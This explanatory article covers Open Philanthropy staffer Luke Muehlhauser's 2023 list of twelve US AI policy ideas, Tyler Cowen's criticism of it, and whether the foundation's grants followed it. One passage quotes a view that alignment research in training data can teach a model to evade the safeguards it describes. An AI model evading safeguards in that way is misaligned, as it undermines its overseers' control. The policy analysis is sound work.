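# The US AI policy ideas favored by Open Philanthropy's governance staff in 2023, and what became of them

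## The list of April 2023: what it proposed and whose views it stated

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). The list proposed that the US government license companies that develop the most capable AI systems, track the chips used to train those systems, set requirements for security and testing, require companies to report incidents, and take several smaller measures. The aim was to lower the risk of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Muehlhauser described the ideas as tentative and as his own.

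Executive orders, export rules and state laws have since included measures that resemble some of the list's proposals. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI governance since about 2015, but the resemblance alone does not establish that these measures carried out a plan set by the list. Other people had proposed the same measures, and governments had their own reasons to act.

### The foundation and its program officer

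Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises wealthy donors and directs grants on their behalf. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) but remained closely tied to the couple. Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and Coefficient Giving's communications director writes in *The story behind our new name* that for most of its history the organization worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Most of the money in 2023 came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Other donors supplied more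 than $100 million in 2024, but that was a recent development.

Muehlhauser joined the foundation in 2015. According to his staff biography, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he started at the foundation as a research analyst on subjects including forecasting and animal consciousness. By 2020 he led its grantmaking on AI governance. He kept the US part of that portfolio until July 2026, when Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took it over. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney, and Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) gives the new name of Muehlhauser's team as "AI Governance & International Policy".

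### Why chips, compute and weights

For technical reasons, most of the twelve ideas apply to computing hardware or to the file that a training run produces.

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, points out that the trained weights amount to a single computer file, and that anyone who obtains it is in the same position as if they had trained the model, without the expense.

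A company can publish its model's weights for anyone to download, or it can keep them secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Even if the weights are secret, others can reproduce some of the model's capabilities through distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher, but it can spread capabilities quickly.

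The other basic quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. One Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so a week's work comes to

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

By the same arithmetic, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a US executive order of October 2023, would take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. A government can write rules for models based on the total operations used to train them, or for computing clusters based on how many operations *per second* they can perform. A computing cluster is a large set of chips networked together so that they can work on one model. Muehlhauser's list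 includes one rule of each kind.

Why should a regulator care about operations at all? Partly because they predict something. Across many experiments, a model's basic measures of performance improve smoothly as its training compute grows, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. The compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. And partly because chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast them with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public. (The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.) Chips are different in four respects:

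- Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance.
- A handful of companies dominate the key steps of the supply chain, so there are few places at which a government has to intervene.

Heim and Koessler both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy had funded. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had nineteen authors, four of whom, including Heim, also worked there. Their agreement with Muehlhauser is therefore somewhat weaker support for him than it looks. The physical facts about chips do not depend on who paid for the paper, though, and the researchers are frank about what a regulator cannot learn from compute. Heim and Koessler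 call it an imperfect proxy for risk and want it used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with tests of the models themselves determining what happens next. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability.

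These weaknesses have grown since 2023. Developers now get much of their improvement from letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, and a training threshold does not count that computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a position emerging in the literature that training thresholds still work as a preliminary screen but are not enough for a whole regulatory system. Muehlhauser offered compute only as the simpler of two ways to define a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. The other was to define it by what it can do, which is closer to the actual worry. But nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, and several of the ideas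 have to apply before or during training.

### From doubt to a list

Muehlhauser had not always been willing to name policies. In late 2020 he explained the grant program to a general audience in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which opened with a success story about nuclear weapons. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose law later paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. Muehlhauser hoped for the same kind of result, in which research funded by a foundation leads to legislation. In a footnote, he warned against taking the comparison further, and in particular against concluding that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority.

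The program focused on "transformative AI", software with an effect on the world at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of that going well. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this sign uncertainty and illustrated its effect with a hypothetical grant of $1 million. If the grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, half as much for the same money. Goals with this kind of uncertainty often fell below the foundation's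 bar. He added that the foundation had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its expectations were still shifting.

He was, if anything, gloomier in 2021. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay for readers who shared his concern with the very long-term future, he wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, perhaps less than a few years earlier, and disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make the world safer. He listed this lack of agreement as one of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking. The others were the shortage of people who shared his outlook and the difficulty of defining research projects that others could usefully do.

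In one attempt to address the second bottleneck, Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it thought knowledgeable and got 107 replies. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked, among other things, how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. Muehlhauser cited it in a footnote to the April 2023 list. The survey's announcement doesn't show whether the twelve ideas were the ones that scored well, because it gives no results, and readers have to request access to a summary.

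Muehlhauser gave few reasons for his change of view. In April 2023 he quoted his earlier doubt, remarked that much had changed, and mentioned recent advances in AI and the many people who had been asking him for policy ideas. He did not directly address the 2020 worry that domestic regulation might favor less careful countries abroad. He came closest in a footnote, where he guessed that the United States could move first with an effective policy and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with its chip export controls of October 2022.

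### The twelve ideas

He said the ideas were in no order. The numbers below are nevertheless his, since other writers have used them.

1. Export controls on software. The government would control the export, to anyone, of frontier models, which it could define by a compute budget such as $1 billion would buy in 2023, so as to limit the spread of the models that probably pose the greatest risk. It would also restrict API access in some ways, because outsiders can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one to a similar level.
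2. Security features on cutting-edge chips. Functions in the hardware or its built-in software would let authorities verify compliance with export controls and domestic rules, monitor activity without exposing trade secrets, limit what a chip can do, or shut it down remotely in an emergency.
3. Tracking of chips, and licenses for big clusters. The government would follow the stocks and flows of chips above a capability threshold and require a license to bring large numbers of them together, so that it could see potentially dangerous concentrations of compute.
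4. Tracking and licenses for frontier models. Developers would need permission to develop such a model, which would show the government where potentially dangerous work was under way and give it more control over the spread of the results.
5. Information security requirements. Developers would have to protect frontier models with extra-stringent cyber, physical and personnel security, during training as well as after it, to keep dangerous models from getting out unintentionally.
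6. Testing and evaluation requirements. Frontier models would undergo extra-stringent safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor. Muehlhauser spelled out no separate purpose here and pointed to the published safety report on OpenAI's GPT-4 as an illustration.
7. Public money for certain kinds of safety research: alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their designers want), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and model evaluation. He warned that loosely specified funding could widen the gap between what models can do and the methods for controlling them.
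8. Public money for research on defensive information security, again to limit unintended spread. He thought that even the broadest funding strategy would help.
9. A narrow antitrust safe harbor. Competing developers would be likelier to cooperate on safety and security if the law more clearly exempted such cooperation from antitrust rules, and careful drafting would have to preserve the basic goals of those rules.
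10. Incident reporting. Developers would tell a regulator about certain harms and close calls, often in confidence, somewhat as airlines do, so that the regulator could see where the dangers lay and respond quickly.
11. Clearer liability. The law would settle when AI developers must answer for concrete harms, including those that follow from negligent security and those that models cause by carrying out actions, to give developers a reason to invest more in safety.
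12. Means of rapid shutdown. Large clusters might have a power cutoff switch that is off the network, for use in an emergency, which as far as he knew most data centers lacked.

In a footnote to the last point, he cited a data center in Strasbourg where the lack of such a switch had made a fire worse. He also noted that a cyberattack could disrupt remote shutdown through the chips themselves, which is presumably why he favored a manual switch.

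The ideas differ a good deal in how much they would restrict developers. Ideas 3 and 4 call for licenses, which a company must obtain before it starts and which an official can refuse. An export control works in much the same way for anyone who wants to send a model abroad. Idea 10 would only require companies to report to the government, without giving it the power to stop them. Ideas 7 and 8 would require nothing of developers because they involve government spending, and the antitrust exemption would remove an obstacle.

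The ideas also depend on each other, as Muehlhauser made explicit. Unless the government tracks chips and licenses clusters, he wrote, the use of undeclared compute can make the rest of the system moot. If a developer had a cluster that no authority knew about, nobody would know to ask for its model license, inspect its security or audit its model, however well Congress had written those rules. He also wrote that without idea 4, the licensing of models, the security requirements are hard to implement. *Certified Safe* explains why, which the list does not. A thief can take a model's weights as soon as training ends, months before a product reaches anyone. A regulator who first hears of the model at its release is too late to protect it, whereas one who must approve it before training can make adequate security a condition of starting.

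Other links are looser. The chip features in idea 2 would help enforce the export controls in idea 1 and provide one of the shutdown mechanisms in idea 12. Research under idea 8 might produce the defenses required under idea 5, and research under idea 7 might produce the tests needed for idea 6. The antitrust exemption, incident reporting and liability are largely independent of the other ideas, and a legislature could pass all three without a way to track chips.

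### Whose views?

Muehlhauser prefaced the list with caveats. He wrote that the opinions were his own, "not Open Philanthropy's", and that they were tentative and might easily change with further analysis. They assumed that AI could bring enormous benefits but that full-blown existential risk from it was also plausible and urgent. None of the options was original to him, and none had received sufficient scrutiny, although all had received far more than the post showed. Any of them might turn out to be net-negative, even if his assumptions were right. To his knowledge, none was ready for immediate implementation, though experts had begun to draft details for most. He explained little of his reasoning, noted that many experts opposed each option and many supported it, and said that the post should not convince anyone.

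The claim about originality is plausible. In *New Survey*, also from 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for third-party audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. These practices overlap heavily with idea 6. The Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey and chose the experts, so the results do not measure opinion at large, but they do show that such ideas were widely shared among the people who discussed them.

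Some facts connect the list to Open Philanthropy as well as to Muehlhauser. The post appeared on the foundation's own website, under its program on advanced AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) announced the post in its newsletter on May 25, 2023, and identified Muehlhauser as the program officer for AI governance and policy, though it wrote only that "he believes" the ideas could help. At the end of the post, Muehlhauser invited anyone with useful skills, networks, funding or other resources for developing or advocating the ideas to fill in a short form. The answers would go to him and some other Open Philanthropy employees, which would be odd if the post were purely a private opinion. He did not try to separate the post from his job, and he disclosed in a footnote that he held an unpaid seat on the board of the AI company Anthropic.

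The phrase "the foundation's agenda" is fair if it means the working views of the officer who ran the AI governance program at the time. He was in charge of AI governance grants, thought these twelve measures would probably reduce the danger, said so on his employer's site, and asked for help in advancing them. That makes the post more than private blogging, but it doesn't make the list a platform that the organization adopted. He denied that it was one, and the newsletter attributed the views to him alone. Even "the staff's ideas" stretches the evidence a little, since he was the list's only author and did not say which colleagues agreed. Whether the foundation's money followed his views has to be checked in the grant records.

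"At the time" deserves some weight too, because the views of the office changed with its holder. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay on taking over US policy in 2026, Watney writes that it is "surprisingly hard to know" which technical red lines would be good to enforce today. For example, the consensus among safety researchers two or three years earlier was to include alignment research in the data that models learn from. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. Watney therefore puts more hope in competent institutions than in particular rules. These doubts sound closer to Muehlhauser's views in 2020 than to those in 2023. Watney does share some of Muehlhauser's themes, wanting independent auditors and an accident investigator for AI modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board,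 and worrying that antitrust law might squash cooperation on safety. The essay's examples do not include licenses for models and clusters.

### What Muehlhauser left out

The longest footnote covers policies he considered but left off the list, and it shows more of his reasoning than the list does.

The first idea is export controls on hardware. The United States had already imposed major controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. He saw both advantages and drawbacks in them. For his purposes, their main advantage was that controls on chipmaking equipment help preserve a single worldwide supply chain, so that later safety measures, such as the chip features of idea 2, can apply to everything it produces. Those measures would not cover a rival supply chain in another country. He added that policymakers who understood the technology would need to maintain the controls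 continually.

He also left out what he called "US boosting", meaning subsidies for semiconductor factories and public funding for AI research and development. A year earlier he had weakly favored such policies. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, because they were likely to bring powerful AI sooner, though he said more analysis could return him to his earlier view. He thought high-skill immigration might be an exception, since it moves talent between countries without creating more of it, but he was unsure, because skilled workers might speed up AI more in the United States than elsewhere. A national research cloud, which would give many researchers large amounts of computing power, was probably left out for a related reason. It would speed up research broadly and let more people train dangerously large models.

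He also left out rules whose only benefit would be to slow AI down. His example was a law declaring that the "fair use" exception in copyright does not cover the data that trains language models. Some such rules might be worth having to buy time, but he thought it more important to be able to slow AI later, during the most dangerous period, than to slow it in 2023. Several of the twelve ideas make more sense given this priority. A licensing office, a register of chips and a cutoff switch do little to hold back AI in the year they are set up, but they leave a government able to hold it back later if it decides that it must.

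Finally, the list omitted new international agreements and institutions. He believed the world needed global regulation, but he had not yet seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective.

### Tyler Cowen's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted all twelve ideas on the blog Marginal Revolution and answered them in two short paragraphs. His post, *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, opens with a note that Muehlhauser was not speaking officially for Open Philanthropy, but it leaves out the other caveats and the long footnote. Readers who found the list there could not see what Muehlhauser had said about subsidies.

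Cowen wrote that some of the ideas would be fine if officials applied them liberally. He observed that new iPhones also need regulatory consent, and that this has not held back progress much. He reserved judgment on ideas 3 to 6, the licenses, security rules and tests, because he could not tell how strict the standard would be or who would decide. This is a fair complaint about the post, and Muehlhauser had conceded it in advance when he wrote that none of the ideas was detailed enough to implement.

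Cowen's sharpest criticism was of idea 2. He thought mandatory security features on chips would amount to a "complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and asked whether he would still be able to bring in a computer from Mexico. No footnote addresses this concern, but the wording of the idea partly does. It covers only cutting-edge chips, which excludes ordinary laptops, and it calls for monitoring that does not leak sensitive intellectual property. That protects companies' secrets, but it leaves open what happens to the privacy of people who rent computing power in the data centers that house these chips. Sastry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to regulating compute, list threats to personal privacy first among its possible unintended consequences, along with leaks of commercial information and the concentration of power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from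 regulation. The proposal was narrower than Cowen feared, but nothing in its text would have prevented a broader version later.

Cowen also predicted that the rules would drive much activity underground. He saw the same danger in restrictions on API access, and asked whether Muehlhauser wanted to ban open-source models. The list never mentions open models, but a control on exports "to anyone", taken literally, would seem to cover a developer who posts weights online. The question was therefore a good one, and it went unanswered in the post. Muehlhauser also expected some developers to hide their compute if they could, but he gave that as a reason to track the chips, while Cowen saw it as a reason to doubt the project. Which conclusion is right depends largely on how easily developers can hide a large cluster. The power consumption figures support Muehlhauser for the biggest training runs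 but are little help with smaller ones.

Cowen opposed idea 11 because he objected in principle to making the supplier of a general-purpose technology, such as AI, legally liable for harm. He promised to write more but gave no argument in the post, and the footnotes again contain no reply. Muehlhauser's wording covers quite different cases. The objection has some force if a customer uses a model to commit fraud, since the developer of a general tool cannot foresee every use. It has much less if a developer guards its weights so carelessly that somebody steals them, because the developer is then negligent itself.

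The footnotes partly answer one of Cowen's objections, that the list was inconsistent. Cowen asked whether Muehlhauser was a closet accelerationist, since the government does so much to speed up AI through the military, research funding and public universities, and the list left all of that alone. By the same logic, he asked, why not shut down high-skill immigration? In the long footnote, Muehlhauser had already said that he weakly expected semiconductor subsidies and public AI research funding to do net harm, that a national research cloud was probably unhelpful, and that he was unsure about immigration. So he had seen the tension, but he only declined to recommend new support and nowhere proposed cutting existing support, which was what Cowen had asked about.

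Cowen also complained, in parentheses, that the program rested on fears nobody had ever modeled. On April 18, the day after publication, Muehlhauser added a paragraph to the post saying he thought the United States generally over-regulates. He made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The survey is some evidence for those fears, but it is not the model Cowen had asked for.

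## Whether the list shaped the grants

If Muehlhauser's list guided Open Philanthropy's spending, the grants it made after April 2023 should match the twelve ideas more closely than its earlier grants did, and their stated purposes should name the ideas. Outsiders can check this, if only roughly. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both published databases of grants, usually with a sentence or two on what the money was for. (Strictly speaking, the foundation recommended most grants, and Good Ventures or another donor paid.)

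If the grants matched the list, that alone would be weak evidence that the list shaped them. Muehlhauser wrote the list and also recommended some of the largest grants, so the two might resemble each other even if he never looked at the list again. They also shared a starting point, since Muehlhauser wrote that his ideas assumed a picture of AI risk like the one in *Most Important Century*, an essay series by his colleague Holden Karnofsky, and the foundation later suggested the same series to people applying for AI governance grants. The lack of a match isn't conclusive either, because a grant described as "general support" may have had specific aims that the description leaves out. It is also hard to tell which came first, since a large grant from May 2023 was probably under discussion before the list came out.

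### Money for institutions

The biggest recipient in this part of the record is the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government and had a part in the October 2023 executive order. In April 2023, the same month as the list, RAND received $5.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny put the money into a training program in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Muehlhauser recommended the gift. The stated reason was Matheny's record at IARPA (a research agency for US intelligence), at a think tank and in the White House.

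Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million in October 2023 on the same terms. The foundation's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives four uses for the money: the training program, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for the study of China. Only the research fund could plausibly have paid for work on the twelve ideas, and Matheny, not the foundation, decided how to divide the money.

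The table adds the later gifts to RAND and the main grants to three other organizations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the British group that employed several of the compute researchers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank in Washington.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
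|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Training program and research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $3,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Four uses, at the president's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $3,011,895 | Salaries and other running costs | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | IAPS | $828,049 | Salaries and other running costs | Good Ventures |
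| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Training program and research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | RAND | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | GovAI | $3,500,000 (three grants) | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
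| April 2025 | IAPS | $11,510,081 | General support for two years | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| June 2025 | GovAI | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| June 2025 | CNAS | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years | Good Ventures |

The six grants to RAND total $32 million, out of about $68 million for the whole table. No idea from the list appears in the grants' stated purposes. Some of these relationships also predate the list. The foundation had supported GovAI in December 2021 and CNAS in July 2022.

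IAPS comes closest to an exception. The funder describes it as a think tank that studies AI policy and standards, compute governance, and international governance. Compute governance means using control over chips to regulate AI, which includes ideas 2 and 3. But the phrase describes the institute rather than the purpose of the grants, which paid for its staff and running costs. Muehlhauser had also deliberately left international governance, another of the institute's three subjects, off the list.

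A foundation can steer policy without naming any policies, by choosing institutions whose researchers already agree with it. GovAI gives the most reason to suspect this. Its annual report for 2023 described a paper that argued for regulating frontier AI and that expert witnesses cited in testimony to both houses of Congress. The report also described a paper on know-your-customer rules, which would require sellers of computing power to establish who is buying it. GovAI's researchers also advised the White House directly. Their *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that developers report training runs above a certain size, that companies wanting more compute face additional review, and that the office enforcing the October 2022 chip controls get a bigger budget.

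These proposals overlap with Muehlhauser's list but don't match it. Reporting a training run is a much lighter duty than getting a license for it, know-your-customer rules are not among the twelve ideas, and he had left hardware export controls off the list. So even a close ally of the foundation, with its general support, gave the government advice that differed from the list. These differences would be harder to explain if the foundation had been giving out the list as instructions.

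Two RAND publications also cover ideas on the list. RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights falls under idea 5. A RAND working paper, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* summarizes, addresses idea 2 by considering how chips could prove cryptographically that their users are complying with rules, and how this could weaken privacy and security. The descriptions of the gifts mention neither publication. If the foundation's money helped pay for them, it came through a fund for which RAND chose the subjects.

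### Grants for a particular idea

Open Philanthropy made its clearest match to the list with a small grant recommendation, $154,801 for Rethink Priorities to study AI governance "with a focus on hardware security features", which is nearly the wording of idea 2. Rethink Priorities is the think tank that had run the survey on intermediate goals. The grant's description dates it only as later than one in March 2022, so it is good evidence that the foundation cared about the idea, but not that anything changed in April 2023. The same is true of a $50,532 grant for a GovAI workshop, where specialists in chip design, large-model infrastructure and governance were to discuss how control of compute might reduce existential risk. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* gives the purpose but no award date.

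Two grants for databases are close to idea 10, incident reporting. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems have caused real harm. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates this grant to February 2023, two months before the list. The other was $223,000 for Lee Foster to build what Open Philanthropy describes as a database of attempts to misuse large language models. Such records could help a regulator decide which incidents matter, but they do not require developers to report incidents, as idea 10 would have.

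The grants match the list most closely on testing. Good Ventures lists grants from May and June 2023 of $1,171,120 for Owain Evans's research group to work on AI evaluations and $1,535,480 to start Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior. Later grants included $125,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute to work on "red-line" evaluations, which test for capabilities that should trigger a response (Open Philanthropy), and $3.39 million in June 2025 for a benchmark of AI hacking ability at the University of California, Berkeley (Good Ventures). The University of Illinois got $615,000 for research on zero-knowledge proofs in AI audits (Open Philanthropy). These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so an auditor could in principle confirm something about a model without seeing its weights.

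Idea 6 was for the government to require developers to test their models, though, and idea 7 was for it to fund research. A foundation that pays for a benchmark does neither. It does make a testing rule easier to write, since a legislature can hardly require tests that don't exist, but good tests are also useful to people who oppose any such rule. The foundation's contribution to a federal research program on safe AI is closer to idea 7.

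Other apparent matches are unsupported or wrong. Open Philanthropy recommended $19,783 for Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, but described the purpose only as legal research on AI governance, which is too general to tie the grant to idea 11. Open Philanthropy also reports that the Institute for Security and Technology received $240,597 for an "AI Chip Export Control Initiative", which concerns the hardware controls that Muehlhauser had left off the list.

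The grants for hardware security, compute, incidents and audits in this subsection total a little over $1.1 million. Including all the evaluation grants, which favors the theory that the list guided spending, raises the total to about $7.4 million, compared with $68 million for the four institutions in the table. These are selected grants from a program that had made more than 320, worth over $450 million, by 2025 (Open Philanthropy), so the exact ratio means little, but the four institutions clearly received much more.

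Other grants supported individuals. Georgetown University, for example, received $246,564 and $239,061 for fellowships in AI and cybersecurity policy (Open Philanthropy), and Horizon, another grantee, places fellows in government. When a grant is made, nobody knows whether a fellow will work on licensing or on something unrelated.

April 2023 doesn't look like a turning point either. The AI grants that Good Ventures lists for January and February 2023 include the incident database, alignment research, a philosophy fellowship with research prizes, and a study of views about AI's future. For June, its *Grants Database* lists programs to train alignment researchers and one grant that does stand out, $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation for "AI Safety Policy Advocacy".

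Open Philanthropy later wound down its support for that group with a $423,500 "exit grant", a last payment that supports an organization while it looks for other donors. If the list had been the platform for a campaign, one would expect more grants like the original one. The Center for AI Safety, which combines research with advocacy, got an exit grant of $1,866,559 in October 2023, enough for about a year according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The grant descriptions give no reasons for ending support. Open Philanthropy still funded some advocacy. The later grants it lists under AI include $2,320,000 for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, both for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, a much broader subject than the list's twelve ideas about AI.

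### The request for proposals

In 2024 Open Philanthropy invited anyone in any country to apply for funding for AI governance work. Its *Request for proposals* listed six subject areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The foundation kept the same description of technical governance and policy development after it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

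About seven of the twelve ideas appear in the details. Under technical governance, the foundation wanted work on compute governance (idea 3), security standards and the protection of model weights (idea 5), and model evaluations (idea 6). Under company policy, it wanted work on incident reporting (idea 10) and third-party audits, and under law, on antitrust (idea 9) and liability (idea 11). It listed *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report on idea 2, as an example of research it might have funded. It also sought work on international governance, which was not among the twelve ideas.

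The foundation did not name licenses for frontier models, which were the most demanding idea on the list. It also did not name export controls on models, public money for research, or emergency shutdown, though an applicant could have proposed any of the four under "policy development".

The case for the list's influence is also strongest in policy development. Muehlhauser had admitted in 2023 that, as far as he knew, none of his ideas was ready to implement. A year later the foundation offered to pay for the missing step, policy proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out. It gave three links to examples of promising policies, without naming the sources, and warned that such policies "typically need more development and debate". Even if one of the links led to the April 2023 list, the list would be only one of several sources of suggestions. The foundation's eleven suggested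 readings include a paper on regulating frontier AI but not the list.

The terms of the request also suggest that staff weren't funding a fixed program. They judged applications on the plausibility of the plan, the applicant's track record and judgment, the risks, the cost and the scale. Agreement with a policy was not a criterion. Among other projects, they hoped to fund studies arguing that an existing proposal would be "unfeasible or unwise", so a critic of licensing could in principle have applied for money to argue against it. They expected many strong applicants to differ significantly from most of the foundation's own AI staff. The request doesn't show how many such critics got grants.

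Staff also did not make the final funding decisions. The foundation might recommend strong applications to Good Ventures or to one of more than 20 other philanthropists, who together turned down most of its recommendations. Open Philanthropy expected those donors to give more than $50 million in the field in 2024 and estimated that all philanthropy for reducing catastrophic AI risk was probably under $200 million a year. By October 16, 2024, so many people had applied that the foundation raised its bar for funding rather than close the program.

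It also ran narrower calls. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced one for research on measuring what models can do and on auditing techniques. This call clearly overlaps with idea 6, but again it covers the research that a testing requirement would need, not the requirement itself.

### What Muehlhauser said about the grants

In November 2024 Muehlhauser publicly answered what he regarded as misconceptions about the foundation's work on catastrophic risks. He wrote that its AI teams spent almost no time directly advocating for specific policies. They funded many people and organizations to develop, debate and advocate for policies, and these grantees often disagreed and sometimes supported nearly opposite measures. He said most of the money had gone to developing talent and to basic research because the foundation was so uncertain about the size of the risk, its timing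 and the remedies. He added that a grant did not mean the foundation endorsed everything the recipient did.

He was defending his employer, which is a reason to discount this somewhat. The list also ended with a form for people willing to help develop or advocate the ideas, which is in tension with his claim. But the amounts support his main point, because a funder pays for training programs, salaries and general support when it wants capable people in place and hasn't decided what they should say.

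The foundation's AI governance chief said he thought frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and he wanted substantial regulatory guardrails on them. He also noted that organizations the foundation had directed money to regularly proposed policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. Anyone who suspects the foundation of favoring regulation is right about him, but his general views don't by themselves show that it favored the twelve particular measures.

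The grants also depended on the main donor's preferences, whatever Muehlhauser thought of a proposal's merits. He said Good Ventures had told the foundation that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, so his team took such proposals to other donors. He maintained that good opportunities of this kind were scarcer than money. A critic in the same exchange doubted this and thought Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups.

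There is published evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's 2025 statement of the foundation's strategy, cites two studies, both by groups it had funded, of whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But RAND's result was inconvenient for anyone citing the risk of biological weapons to argue for urgent regulation, and the foundation kept funding RAND. The foundation also gave the top prize in an essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking.

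This doesn't make the portfolio a fair sample of opinion. Researchers who disagree about pathogens may still agree that catastrophic risk from AI deserves millions of dollars of study, and that shared premise probably influences policy more than any item on the list. Muehlhauser said that the foundation had also funded people who rejected the premise, and that hundreds of its grantees had major disagreements about the fundamentals of its work on catastrophic risks. Still, most of the largest grants went to organizations that exist to address such risks.

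So the list looks much more like a by-product of the grant program than a plan for it. In April 2023 Muehlhauser wrote down some of his ideas about what might reduce the danger from AI, and the same outlook led him to fund people who worked on those subjects, among many others. A few grants were for ideas on the list, most clearly the one for hardware security features. The grants would probably have been almost the same if he had never published it.

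### The foundation's own statement in 2025

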